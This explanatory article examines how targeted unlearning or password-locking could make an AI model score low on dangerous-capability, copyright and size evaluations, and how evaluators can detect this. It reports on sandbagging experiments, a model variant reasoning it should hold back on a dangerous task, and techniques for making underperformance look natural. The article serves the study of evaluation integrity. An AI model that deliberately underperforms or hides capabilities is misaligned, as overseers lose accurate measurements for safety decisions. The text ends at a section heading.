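# Targeted Unlearning as a Way to Understate an AI Model's Capability, and How Evaluators Can Check

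## What capability evaluations measure and what unlearning does

A capability evaluation tests what an AI model can do, such as answer questions about virology or find a flaw in a piece of software. AI companies, government institutes and independent groups run these tests on large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents. One purpose is to find out whether a model could help someone build a weapon or break into a network. Machine unlearning is a family of techniques for making a trained model lose something it has learned. Much of the research on it has had protective aims, such as honouring a person's request to delete their data.

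A provider, the company that trains or serves the model under evaluation, may benefit from a low score on a test of dangerous knowledge. It could try to get one through targeted unlearning, which is further training meant to remove chosen knowledge from a model while keeping its other abilities. Researchers have built models that underperform by design to study the problem, but there is no documented case of a provider using unlearning to mislead an evaluator. An evaluator who sees a low score still has to decide whether the capability is absent, hidden, or missing only from the part of the subject that the test covers.

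### How a score becomes a decision

Large developers tie their safeguards to what a model can do. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, a rulebook for severe risks, OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches the "High" capability threshold until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. The ratings differ by subject. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats three new models as High in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, but not in AI self-improvement, and describes safeguards adapted to each model's profile. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), published a few months earlier, describes that model as the company's first general-purpose one with mitigations for High cyber capability.

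Anthropic's rules began the same way. The first version of its policy matched capability levels with required mitigations, and the company committed to pause if it could not put them in place, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. Anthropic substantially rewrote the policy in February 2026. A 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* still lists capability thresholds that would call for heightened mitigations, but now as part of its recommendations for the whole industry.

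A weak result does not always lead to lighter safeguards. OpenAI chose to activate its High safeguards for biology for *ChatGPT agent* as a precaution, while conceding that it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. A less cautious provider could cite the same lack of evidence as a reason not to activate such safeguards.

Most unlearning research uses the test from *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024), a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. WMDP stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. The questions cover precursors, neighbours and components of hazardous knowledge, because publishing the hazardous facts themselves would be dangerous. The paper argues that a model with a low score likely lacks the knowledge a malicious user would need, whereas a model with a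 high score may still be harmless, since it may lack the reasoning to combine facts into a plan. It also suggests that a score above some threshold could flag a model for fuller evaluation, for example by biosecurity experts.

That is a sensible way to run a screening test. The fuller evaluation will correct a score that is too high, but if the score is too low, there may be no fuller evaluation. Li and colleagues themselves warn that relying on WMDP alone could give a false sense of safety after unlearning.

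### Facts and skills

A model that answers a question correctly may be recalling a fact or exercising a skill, and usually does some of both. A fact, such as the melting point of a compound, can be stated in a line and tested with a single question. It appears in identifiable passages of text, so anyone who wants a model to lose it can collect those passages and train against them. A model learns a skill such as debugging from a huge number of examples, none of which contains the skill itself, and then applies it to programs that weren't in those examples, so there is no list of items to delete.

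*Position* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026), which argues that researchers overuse the word "unlearning", calls such a skill a derived capability. In its example, a company trains a model on mathematical reasoning written by another firm's model, without permission, and later has to delete that data. The company could train its model to fail every question in the dataset, but the model might still be better at mathematics than it would have been without the data, because it gained a general ability. Removing that ability would mean making the model worse at mathematics across the board, to the level it would have reached without the data. The paper also cites experiments on poisoned training data, which an attacker has planted to induce some indirect bad behaviour. Existing unlearning methods often failed to remove the behaviour even when the forget set consisted entirely of the poisoned samples.

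Facts can't be perfectly separated from one another either. If a model is to forget that Paris is the capital of France, someone has to decide whether it should still be able to state that the Eiffel Tower stands in the French capital. In practice, developers delete facts in bulk, by topic, and damage some related knowledge in the process. This method is crude, but it can be enough to change a test score.

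### The unlearning objective

In the strict sense that Yoon and colleagues defend, unlearning has a clear standard of success. Take a training dataset $D$ and a part of it, $F$, whose influence someone wants gone. Unlearning has worked if the resulting model is indistinguishable, or nearly so, from a model trained from scratch on $D$ without $F$. Few can afford to retrain a large model for the sake of one deletion, so developers fine-tune the existing model instead. They use a forget set, the data whose influence they want to remove, and a retain set, data on which they want performance to stay as it was. The usual objective has a term for each:

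$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}}(\theta) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The forget loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}}$ is low when the model does badly on the forget set, and the retain loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$ is low when the model still does well on the retain set. The number $\lambda \geq 0$ sets the trade-off between the two losses. When $\lambda$ is zero, nothing protects the rest of the model, and when it is very large, the model hardly changes. *A Survey of Machine Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Li, Geng and colleagues, 2025) expresses the same idea with a minus sign in front of the forget term, because it defines that term as the model's prediction error on the forget set, which unlearning is supposed to increase.

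The simplest method is gradient ascent. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to make the correct text more probable, while gradient ascent adjusts them to make the text in the forget set less probable. Used alone, gradient ascent tends to ruin the model, which starts to produce uniform, low-quality output on everything. Evaluators would notice this because the model would also fail the harmless tests. The retain term prevents this damage, which makes unlearning useful as a safety measure but would also let an artificially low score pass for a natural gap in knowledge.

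### RMU, a method from 2024

Along with the benchmark, Li and colleagues introduced a method called Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU). Unlike most training, which works on a model's outputs, RMU works on the model's activations, the vectors of numbers that each layer computes for each token (a word or piece of a word) and passes to the next layer.

The procedure starts with two copies of the model. One stays frozen as a reference while the other goes through training. The forget set for biology consists of scientific papers, including those from which the experts drew the test questions, and the forget set for cybersecurity consists of passages from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The retain set is general text from Wikipedia. RMU then draws one random direction $\mathbf{u}$, holds it fixed, and picks one of the earlier layers. On hazardous text, the forget loss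 pulls that layer's activations towards a scaled-up version of the random direction:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_{\text{forget}}}\left[\frac{1}{L_x}\sum_{t \in x} \lVert M_{\text{updated}}(t) - c\,\mathbf{u} \rVert_2^2\right]$$

$M_{\text{updated}}(t)$ is the layer's activation for token $t$ in the copy under training, $L_x$ is the number of tokens in the text $x$, and $c$ sets how large the target vector is. On harmless text, the retain loss penalises any drift from the frozen copy:

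$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_{\text{retain}}}\left[\frac{1}{L_x}\sum_{t \in x} \lVert M_{\text{updated}}(t) - M_{\text{frozen}}(t) \rVert_2^2\right]$$

Training minimises the weighted sum of the two and changes the weights of only three layers. When the trained model processes text about reverse genetics, for example, the chosen layer outputs large, meaningless activations that later layers can make little use of. The activations for a question about history remain much as they were before unlearning.

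Li and colleagues tried this on three open models. Scores are percentages of correct answers, and guessing gives 25.

| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU (general knowledge) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 |

MMLU is a standard multiple-choice test across dozens of academic subjects. Zephyr-7B lost about five sixths of its margin over guessing on the biology questions, and about three per cent of its margin on MMLU. The three older methods tested for comparison did much worse. Each cut Zephyr's MMLU score by between 7 and 17 points and left its biology score above 43. The forget set excluded the chemistry part of WMDP, and Zephyr's score on that part stayed at 45.8.

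Zephyr's average MMLU score fell by one point, so an evaluator who looks only at the average would miss larger losses in some subjects. Its score on virology fell from 52.4 to 25.9, about what guessing would produce, and its score on computer security fell from 65.0 to 45.0. Its score on college biology fell less, from 68.1 to 63.2.

RMU also did not need the test questions. Zephyr's accuracy on 122 biology questions withheld as too sensitive to publish was close to its accuracy on the public biology questions, both before and after unlearning. Keeping an evaluation secret therefore offers less protection than it seems to if the provider can guess its subject.

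These figures date from 2024 and come from models that are small and weak by present standards, so they are weak evidence of how cleanly anyone could do the same to a current frontier model. Researchers still work from them. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) builds on RMU but criticises its perturbations as unstructured and applied without regard to which features they affect. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) still describes WMDP accuracy beside a single MMLU figure as the conventional evaluation, and its subjects include newer models such as Qwen3-32B. The same paper reports that RMU, which had worked on another forget set, failed on a benchmark that asks a model to forget a set of news articles. RMU and three variants of it left Zephyr-7B's fluency on those articles unchanged to two decimal places.

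### Suppression and removal

The models in the table may have lost the knowledge itself or only the ability to express it. Suppressed knowledge is still in the weights and someone can recover it, but a model would have to relearn knowledge that was removed.

Suppose a model has learned twelve facts about an obscure town, including that its bridge opened in 1911, and gets all twelve wrong after unlearning. An evaluator then fine-tunes it briefly on six of the facts, leaving out the bridge, and asks when the bridge opened. If the model answers 1911, the date was still in the weights after unlearning, because the fine-tuning data didn't contain it. If the model still guesses, the date is probably gone, and the model would have to be given it again. Before the fine-tuning, the model would have had the same score in both cases.

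The original evidence on whether RMU removes knowledge or only suppresses it is mixed. Li and colleagues trained linear probes, simple classifiers that predict the right answer from the model's activations, and these did only slightly better than chance. An automated search for adversarial prompts failed to extract answers from the unlearned Yi-34B in 2,500 steps, but succeeded on the original model in fewer than 50. However, the search covered just two prompts, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that a method which changes only three layers "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it". When they fine-tuned an unlearned model on the cybersecurity forget set, its score recovered. The forget set could have taught the model those facts afresh, but later relearning experiments suggest that the knowledge had been suppressed. Yoon and colleagues class RMU as obfuscation, and WMDP as a measure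 of suppressed capability rather than of unlearning in the strict sense.

### When unlearning is sandbagging

van der Weij, Hofstätter and colleagues (2025), in *AI Sandbagging*, define sandbagging as "strategic underperformance on an evaluation". The strategy may be the model's own or its developer's, and they note that either may have an incentive to understate what the system can do. They prompted GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, leading models of the time, to fail dangerous-capability tests while keeping up their scores on harmless ones. They also trained password-locked models, which hide a capability unless a certain string is present, and the hiding carried over to WMDP although the training data was synthetic.

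In the definition of sandbagging, "strategic" excludes accidents, such as a privacy deletion that happens to lower a biology score. "Underperformance" means that the model can do better than it did, given good elicitation (the prompting, tooling or training that brings out a model's best performance). A provider that truly removes a body of dangerous knowledge, and then serves the same model that it submitted for testing, has not sandbagged, because the model is less capable. The low score is misleading if the knowledge is only suppressed, so that a user with fine-tuning access could recover it, if the provider submits the unlearned model but serves the original, or if the forget set follows the test so closely that the model keeps the rest of the dangerous knowledge.

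Evidence that a provider has used unlearning therefore does not by itself prove wrongdoing, because there are good reasons to use it. Li and colleagues designed RMU for safety: if the knowledge is gone before the model goes into service, a jailbreak (a prompt that gets round the model's training to refuse) has nothing to extract. They also recommend keeping two versions, an unlearned one for the public and the original for approved users such as security professionals and virologists. A provider that followed this advice openly would have two models with very different scores and be doing nothing wrong. Privacy is another reason, since European data protection law gives people a right to erasure. Copyright and licensing disputes are a third, and Yoon and colleagues cite the lawsuits that authors have brought against OpenAI and Meta. Unlearning counts against a provider if the provider conceals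 it, or if the model it submitted differs from the model it serves.

### What an evaluator may see

How well an evaluator can answer these questions depends on the access the provider allows. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts access into black-box, grey-box and white-box. Four kinds of permission matter most to an evaluator who is trying to interpret a low score.

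| The evaluator gets | Level | Use when the score is low |
|---|---|---|
| Answers, sometimes with the model's written reasoning | Black-box | Rephrase questions, vary the prompts, look for signs of refusal or deliberate failure |
| Token probabilities | Grey-box | See how much weight the model gives the right answer even when it picks a wrong one |
| Permission to fine-tune on the evaluator's own data | Grey-box | Test whether missing knowledge returns |
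| Weights and internal activations | White-box | Look inside the model for suppressed knowledge, and run any training or intervention |

A provider can grant some of these permissions without others. For example, it can let an evaluator fine-tune a model through an interface while keeping the weights on its own servers. This lowers the risk of theft, which is the main argument against generous access. Charnock and colleagues note that even token probabilities can reveal details of a model's size and architecture, and that fine-tuning can produce datasets and bypass strategies that would help an attacker if they leaked. They think technical and legal safeguards can likely manage these risks.

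*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) adds "outside-the-box" access, which covers training methods, data, documentation and the provider's internal test results. This access could be more useful than any experiment for detecting targeted unlearning, because a training record may list the forget set.

Most outside evaluators have far less to work with. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), third-party evaluation still depends on the developer's discretion, is often limited to black-box access, and rarely begins more than a few weeks before launch. Charnock and colleagues report that two outside evaluators, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute, had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025.

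## Which evaluations a targeted removal can lower, and when the low score misleads

Before looking for signs of unlearning, an evaluator should ask what decision depends on the score and who gains if it is low. Suppose a company's own tests show that its new model is far better than people at changing voters' minds. The company knows which benchmark a regulator is about to use to test the model's persuasiveness, so it trains the model to do badly on that benchmark. The model passes, and political campaigns are soon using it with its persuasive ability intact. Volkswagen did much the same with its diesel cars, whose software cut emissions only during official tests.

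A low score can also mislead when nobody intended it to. The training data might include weaker models' wrong answers to the same test, and the new model might reproduce them. A coding test might use only Python when the model is much better at other languages. An evaluator has to correct for these errors too, but they are no reason to distrust the provider.

A provider benefits from a low score on a test of dangerous capability if the score lets it launch sooner or with lighter safeguards, and from a low score on a test for copied text if authors are suing it. It usually wants to rank first on coding and mathematics leaderboards, so a low score there is more likely to be genuine. A motive doesn't show that the provider lowered a score deliberately, but it can help evaluators with limited time decide which scores to check.

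### Four explanations for a low score

If a provider has used unlearning and a score has fallen, the knowledge may be gone from the model the provider serves. In that case the low score is accurate, whatever the provider's motive, because users can't extract knowledge that the model no longer contains. The evaluator still has to confirm that the tested model and the served model are the same.

Unlearning may instead suppress the knowledge without removing it. The score is then a fair guide to what an ordinary user will get, but it can understate what someone could get by fine-tuning the model or finding a prompt that defeats the suppression. This matters most if the provider publishes the weights, since anyone can then fine-tune the model and the provider can't withdraw it.

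The model may also have lost only the tested items. For example, a subject might consist of 10,000 facts, of which a model knows 8,000. A test samples 200 of the facts at random, with four answer choices each. The model knows about 160 of the answers and guesses 10 of the other 40 correctly, for a score of 85%. If the provider deletes those 160 facts, the expected score falls to 25%, the same as guessing. The model still knows 7,840 facts, and it would score about 84% on a fresh sample of 200 questions. Real facts are more connected than this, so deleting some would damage others, but a model could still fail the test while keeping most of its knowledge of the subject.

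Finally, even complete and honest removal makes a low score misleading when evaluators use the score to infer something that unlearning doesn't change. Some evaluators estimate a model's size from its knowledge of rare facts, and others treat its ability to recite a book as evidence that the book was in its training data. Unlearning can lower both scores without changing the model's size or whether the book was in its training data.

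### A ranking by exposure

An evaluation is more exposed if a provider can lower its score by removing little from the model, and if the removal does little visible damage elsewhere. The ranking below lists six types of evaluation from most to least exposed. It is partly guesswork, because no experiment has applied one unlearning method to all six and compared the results.

| Type of evaluation | What a provider would have to remove | Support for the rank |
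|---|---|---|
| Fixed public question set | The items on the list | Inference from the arithmetic above |
| Multiple-choice knowledge test | Knowledge of the topic | Experiments on small models |
| Test for copied text or training-data membership | The wording of particular texts | Indirect and mixed |
| Private or freshly written questions | The topic, without seeing the questions | Inference, though experiments show that secrecy gives limited protection |
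| Long practical task | A skill, or a fact that the task can't do without | Inference, with some indirect evidence |
| Task with search tools | The ability to use what the model looks up | Inference |

The types overlap. WMDP, for example, is both a fixed public set and a multiple-choice test, so it is about as vulnerable to targeted removal as an evaluation can be.

### Knowledge tests, public and private

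A provider can build a forget set directly from a public test, since it has the questions and often the answers. If the test is multiple-choice, each answer is a single letter, so the evaluator also can't tell from a wrong answer whether the model never knew the fact or can no longer express it. A written answer gives the evaluator more to examine, such as partial knowledge or an explanation that doesn't fit the conclusion.

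Private questions protect against the deletion of individual items. Current examples include RiemannBench, a private set of 25 research-level mathematics problems, and ArXivMath, which takes new problems each month from recent papers. If a provider has deleted only public items, the model should do noticeably better on a private set of similar difficulty. In the made-up example, the model would score 25% on the public set and 84% on the private set, and the private score has a standard error of less than three points. A small gap is weak evidence of deletion. On a benchmark of legal work, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 models gives the older Claude Opus 4.8 a score of 9.6 on the public tasks and 10.4 on a held-out set, a difference that could easily come from the choice of tasks.

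Keeping test questions secret gives much less protection against a provider that removes a whole topic. RMU cut accuracy on the withheld WMDP questions about as much as on the public ones. Van der Weij and colleagues password-locked two small open models, Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B, by training them only on synthetic questions, and both then scored lower on WMDP without the password. A provider could therefore lower its model's score by training on questions it wrote itself, without seeing the evaluator's.

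van der Weij and colleagues also looked at how natural the low score could appear. A strong model that suddenly answers at random on one subject invites suspicion. They found that they could get both frontier and smaller models to aim for a specific score, either by prompting or by password-locking. A provider could use the same technique to land a little below a threshold instead of far below it. They also trained a large model, Llama 3 70B, to give the answers that the much smaller Llama 2 7B would give, so that even its mistakes would resemble those of a weaker model. They call their success at this "mediocre".

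These experiments produced conditional underperformance, which is different from unlearning. The model kept the knowledge, and the password restored its performance at once. The researchers designed it this way so that they could verify that the model still had the ability. An unlearned model has no password and may have lost the knowledge. The experiments show that training on stand-in questions can affect a real test, but not that removal would spread from one set of questions to another in the same way. The result on WMDP's withheld questions is better evidence for that.

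The experiments used models from 2024 and earlier, but the prompting part needed no special technique, and today's models are far more capable. The experiments did not test whether a model would underperform without being instructed to.

### Tests for copied text

A copying test measures how much of a known text a model can reproduce. The results matter in copyright lawsuits because several AI companies have argued that their models don't store copies of the books they learned from, or that their safeguards stop users from extracting the text. A company facing such a lawsuit would benefit from a low score.

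Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, found that such a score can be badly wrong. They tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 on 81 copyrighted books by 47 authors. They cut books into excerpts of 300 to 500 words, had GPT-4o summarise the plot of each excerpt, and fine-tuned the models to expand a summary back into the original text. Then they gave the models summaries of books that were not in the fine-tuning data, and collected 100 attempts at each excerpt. Their main measure is the share of a book that the attempts reproduce word for word:

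$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{words of the book in a matching run of five or more words}}{\text{all words of the book}}$$

They left out phrases that already appeared in the prompt, since a model could simply repeat those.

Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o reproduced 7.36% of a book on average and never produced a matching run longer than 26 words. After fine-tuning, the models reproduced up to 85–90% of some books, with single runs of more than 460 words. Models fine-tuned only on Haruki Murakami's novels could recite books by more than 30 unrelated authors.

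Tests by Liu and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning on familiar text reactivated what the models had already memorised, rather than teaching them a literary style that produced some matches by chance. They trained models on different material and tested them on *The Handmaid's Tale*. Training on Virginia Woolf's novels, which are out of copyright and almost certainly in the models' original training data, worked about as well as training on Murakami's. Training on synthetic stories in the same format brought back very little.

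The highest figures come from the most thoroughly memorised books. When the training and test authors differed, average coverage across the three models was 48.5%, and about three quarters of the covered words were in runs of only five to nine words. A single run that short is weak evidence of copying, but the coverage expected by chance, estimated from unrelated books, is well below these results. The long runs are much harder to explain without memorisation.

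Llama 3.1 405B gives the clearest evidence of what happened to the memorised text, because Meta released the model both before and after instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Coverage reached 92.0% in the original model. Instruction tuning lowered it to between 10.5% and 24.5%, depending on the book, and fine-tuning on Murakami raised it back to between 49.7% and 80.3%. An auditor who tested only the instruction-tuned version would have concluded that the model had memorised little.

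As far as the study shows, none of these models had gone through unlearning. Ordinary assistant training had suppressed the text, and a provider that deliberately trained against a particular book might remove more of it. The attempt might also fail, as RMU did on the benchmark of news articles mentioned earlier, where the unlearned model remained as fluent on the articles as before. Because the evidence is mixed, copying tests rank below multiple-choice tests.

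Output filters can lower the score without changing the model. Liu and colleagues report that Gemini 2.5 Pro often returned an empty response with a code for recitation, along with the name of the book and the position of the passage. An auditor could easily account for a filter that disclosed this much. If the filter returned a paraphrase instead, an auditor with black-box access could easily mistake the filtering for a gap in the model's memory.

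### Tests for training-data membership

A membership test tries to establish whether a particular text was in the training data. A simple version measures how surprising the model finds the text. For a text $x$ of $L$ tokens, the auditor computes the average surprise

$$s(x) = -\frac{1}{L}\sum_{t=1}^{L}\log p_{\theta}(x_t \mid x_{<t}),$$

where $p_{\theta}(x_t \mid x_{<t})$ is the probability that the model gives to each token after reading the ones before it. The auditor compares the result with $s$ for similar texts that the model can't have seen, such as articles published after its training ended. If $s(x)$ is much lower, the model probably trained on $x$.

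Gradient ascent on $x$ raises this quantity. A provider that wanted to hide its use of a book could, in principle, raise $s$ until the book looked like any unseen text. This is an inference from how the test works, and doing it would be hard, because raising $s$ too far would make the book look unusually unfamiliar. If it succeeded, the auditor would be wrong about whether the book was used in training. That matters to a court deciding whether a company used a pirated book, because the answer depends on what happened during training, regardless of later changes to the model.

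Success at extracting text is therefore much more informative than failure. If a model recites hundreds of words in a row, it must have seen them somewhere. Liu and colleagues searched for long recited passages in two collections of web text totaling more than 8 trillion tokens. About 90% of passages longer than 150 words had no exact match, which suggested that the models had learned from whole books rather than excerpts on websites. When the researchers ignored differences in capitalization and punctuation, only about 13% had no match, which weakens this evidence. They also found 80 of the 81 books in at least one of two pirated collections. If unlearning had stopped the models from reciting the passages, the researchers would have had nothing to search for, but the pirated copies would have been just as likely to be in the training data.

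### Practical tasks and search tools

In a long practical task, a model has to plan, try things, notice errors and recover from them. FrontierSWE, a current example, gives the model 20 hours for each of 17 engineering problems. Much of the skill needed for such work is general, and a provider that damaged this general skill would also damage the product it wants to sell.

Cybersecurity offers some indirect evidence. Anthropic disclosed in April 2026 that it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" cyber capabilities while training Claude Opus 4.7. The model had weaker cyber skills than the company's strongest model at the time, but it was also less capable in general, so the comparison doesn't show how well the efforts worked.

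Anthropic left cyber-focused training out of Claude Opus 5, but the model's cyber performance still rose as its general abilities improved (Quartz, 2026). In tests on open-source software, it found vulnerabilities 79.4% of the time, against 80% for Mythos 5, which Anthropic reserves for vetted partners. It turned its findings into working exploits in only 4 of the challenges, compared with 13 for Mythos 5. Finding flaws seems to follow closely from programming skill, while building an exploit may depend more on specialised knowledge that a provider could withhold or remove. However, leaving out training isn't the same as unlearning, and the two models differ in other ways.

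Targeted removal is more likely to lower the score on a practical task when everything depends on one step. A model that has lost a fact it needs halfway through will fail a pass-or-fail test even though its other skills are intact. Tests that give credit for partial progress reduce this problem. ExploitBench, which measures how well models can exploit known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome, splits the work into 16 stages and records how many a model reaches. An evaluator can then see whether a model is weak throughout or stops abruptly at one point.

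Evaluations that allow search tools come last in the ranking because a model can look up a fact that was removed. In Anthropic's results on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, Mythos 5 leads OpenAI's GPT-5.5 by 17.6 points without tools and 12.3 points with them. The weaker model gained more from tools, as one would expect if they partly make up for missing knowledge, though the systems may also differ in how well they use tools.

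A search tool may help less if unlearning has changed how the model processes text. RMU disrupts the model's activations whenever it processes text on the targeted subject, possibly including a page it has just looked up, so an RMU-trained model might fail even when the page contains the answer. Nobody appears to have tested this on a large scale. If search restores the score, the evaluator knows that a user with a search engine could get the result, but still doesn't know whether the information was in the weights.

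### Claude Fable 5

One disclosed case shows how a public score can fall below what a model's weights can do. In June 2026 Anthropic released the same model as Claude Mythos 5, for a small number of vetted partners, and as Claude Fable 5, for general use. Both have the same weights, but Fable 5 has extra classifiers, separate AI systems that check requests for signs of misuse. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, when the classifiers flag a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or suspected distillation (training another model on Claude's outputs), the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers it and the user receives a notice. Anthropic expected this to affect fewer than 5% of sessions.

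The scores that Anthropic published for the three models show where the safeguards matter. All are percentages.

| Test | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro (software engineering) | 80.3 | 80 | 69.2 |
| OSWorld-Verified (using a computer) | 85.0 | 85.0 | 83.4 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line work) | 88.0 | 84.3 | 82.7 |
| ExploitBench (exploiting software flaws) | 78 | not reported | 40 |

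On the first two tests, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 score almost the same. On Terminal-Bench, about a fifth of Fable 5's attempts switched to Opus 4.8 partway through, and the score fell by 3.7 points. On ExploitBench, the classifiers flagged 407 of 410 attempts. Anthropic reports no ExploitBench score for Fable 5 because Fable 5's cyber performance is nearly identical to Opus 4.8's. An outside evaluator who tested Fable 5 in the usual way would therefore probably have measured a score near 40, although the same weights score 78 without the safeguards.

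Through the programming interface, Fable 5 refused flagged questions by default, and outside evaluators could either pass them to Opus 4.8 or count them as failures. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026), from a company that runs independent benchmarks, explains that the company used Opus 4.8 as a fallback because Fable 5 refused many biology and cybersecurity questions. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that Vals AI's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, was 93.18% with the fallback and 55.56% with refusals counted as failures. Counting refusals as failures moved Fable 5 from second place to 94th. Anthropic's own figure for Mythos 5 on the same questions is 94.1%.

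A reader who saw only the 55.56% might conclude that the model knew little science. With the fallback, the score looks reasonable but combines answers from two models. Artificial Analysis (2026), another benchmarking company, found that Opus 4.8 had handled 9% of the questions on its test of factual knowledge, yet it took Fable 5's high accuracy as a hint that the model might be larger than its predecessors. If Opus 4.8 knew less than Fable 5 on those questions, the combined score would understate what Fable 5 had memorised.

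Some switches were easy to miss because Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, recorded them in a separate log and not in the answer itself. The organisers of a test called Agents' Last Exam searched those logs and separated the results. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed alone, while the pass rate was 17.6% on tasks that the safeguards diverted to Opus 4.8. The organisers could see this gap, but it isn't a clean measure of how much the safeguards lowered Fable 5's score, because the two groups contained different tasks.

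The arrangement continued with the next version. In September 2026, Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reported a Terminal-Bench score of 85.02% with fallback models and 79.03% when the tasks those models handled were counted as failures. Fallback models handled 23 of the 267 tasks, so the difference between the scores means they passed 16 of them.

Opus 4.8's cyber score is a better guide than Mythos 5's to what Fable 5 offers the public, as long as users can't get round the classifiers. Anthropic says the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards a general way to do so during a brief initial test. Mythos 5's score matters more for judging what could happen if the weights leaked. Evaluators could estimate the difference because Anthropic published cyber scores for Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 and explained when Opus 4.8 would answer in Fable 5's place. Some outside testers also had access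 to the stronger version. METR, an independent evaluation group, ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks.

### Is there a deliberate case?

There is no documented case of a provider using unlearning, or any other hidden change to a model, to get a misleadingly low score from an evaluator. Fable 5's classifiers are not an example, because they screen requests without changing the weights, and Anthropic announced them. The experiment on Opus 4.7 did involve training, but Anthropic disclosed that too.

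The nearest thing to concealment was Anthropic's original safeguard for requests about developing frontier AI models. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, quotes the announcement that "these safeguards will not be visible to the user". Fable 5 would still have answered, but less effectively, for example because of changes to the prompt or to its internal activations. After strong criticism, Anthropic replaced this within 48 hours with a visible switch to Opus 4.8. Anthropic said it was concerned about speeding up other developers, and it had described the plan in a public document. An evaluator who hadn't read that document could still have recorded a low score for Fable 5's skill at AI development, with nothing in the answers to explain it.

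The lack of documented cases is weaker evidence than it would be if outsiders could look properly. Most of them see only a model's answers, and providers' own checks often look for a different problem. Before releasing the two models, Anthropic had another of its models read 2,440 transcripts from evaluations of biology, cybersecurity and AI research, looking for refusals, deliberate errors or signs that the model had considered either. For the biology tests, the company used a version of Mythos 5 without the usual training to refuse harmful requests, so that refusals would be less likely to lower the score. A researcher reviewed the nine most suspicious transcripts and found two in which this version had reasoned that it should not try too hard to help a dangerous design evade safety screening. Anthropic calls the motive concerning and says this version might hold back in other circumstances,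 but thinks it unlikely that the results were significantly affected. It found no concerning sandbagging by the final Mythos 5. A check like this can catch a model that holds back if signs of it appear in what the model writes. A model that had lost the knowledge through unlearning would have nothing to hold back, and its transcripts would contain only ordinary wrong answers.

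## How forgetting rare facts lowers an estimate of model size

A language model's size is its number of parameters. Companies that sell access to closed models rarely disclose it. Outsiders can try to estimate it from a model's price and speed, but these also depend on the provider's profit margin and on how cheaply it runs the model, so the estimate can easily be wrong by a factor of two. They can also test the model on obscure facts, such as the founding year of a provincial museum. Larger models tend to answer more of these questions correctly, and a model can't work out such facts by reasoning. Artificial Analysis, for example, treated Claude Fable 5's factual accuracy as a hint about its size.

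A provider might want a model to look smaller than it is, perhaps to hide its costs from competitors or to avoid a rule that applies only above a certain size. It could try to make the model forget the rare facts that these estimates rely on. Few customers would miss them, so the product might suffer little. There is no documented case of a provider doing this.

### How much a parameter can store

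The approach starts from a limit on how much a network can memorise. Allen-Zhu and Li (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured that limit by training models from scratch on biographies of invented people. They had generated the facts at random, so they knew how much information the texts contained, and a model couldn't infer one fact from another. Each fact consists of a name, an attribute and a value, such as a person, "birthday" and a date. If each of $n$ people has one attribute with $D$ equally likely values, storing the values takes

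$$n \log_2 D$$

bits, plus some more for the names and for the list of possible values. A founding year that could equally well be any of 1,024 years takes 10 bits.

After enough training, the models stored about 2 bits per parameter, whatever their depth or width. At that rate a model with 7 billion parameters can hold 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li estimate is more than English Wikipedia and English textbooks contain together. Other researchers later used a different method and arrived at 3.6 bits, so the limit is probably somewhere between 2 and 4. If a model demonstrably holds $B$ bits of knowledge and a parameter can store at most $c$ bits, the number of parameters $N$ must satisfy

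$$N \geq \frac{B}{c}.$$

A model that holds 14 billion bits therefore needs at least 7 billion parameters if $c$ is 2, and at least 3.5 billion if $c$ is 4.

The inequality gives only a minimum size, because a model can have far more capacity than it uses. Allen-Zhu and Li's models reached 2 bits per parameter only after training on each fact about 1,000 times. With 100 exposures, they stored about 1 bit per parameter. Compressing the trained weights to 4 bits each lowered capacity to 0.7 bits per parameter, but compressing them to 8 bits did not lower it.

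Junk text in the training data made the biggest difference. When there were seven junk tokens for every useful one, and each useful fact appeared 100 times, the models stored about 20 times less useful knowledge. Putting a special marker in front of the useful text limited the reduction to a factor of two. Two models of the same size could therefore differ about tenfold in how much they know, depending on whether their developers marked the useful text.

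### From 1,400 questions to a parameter count

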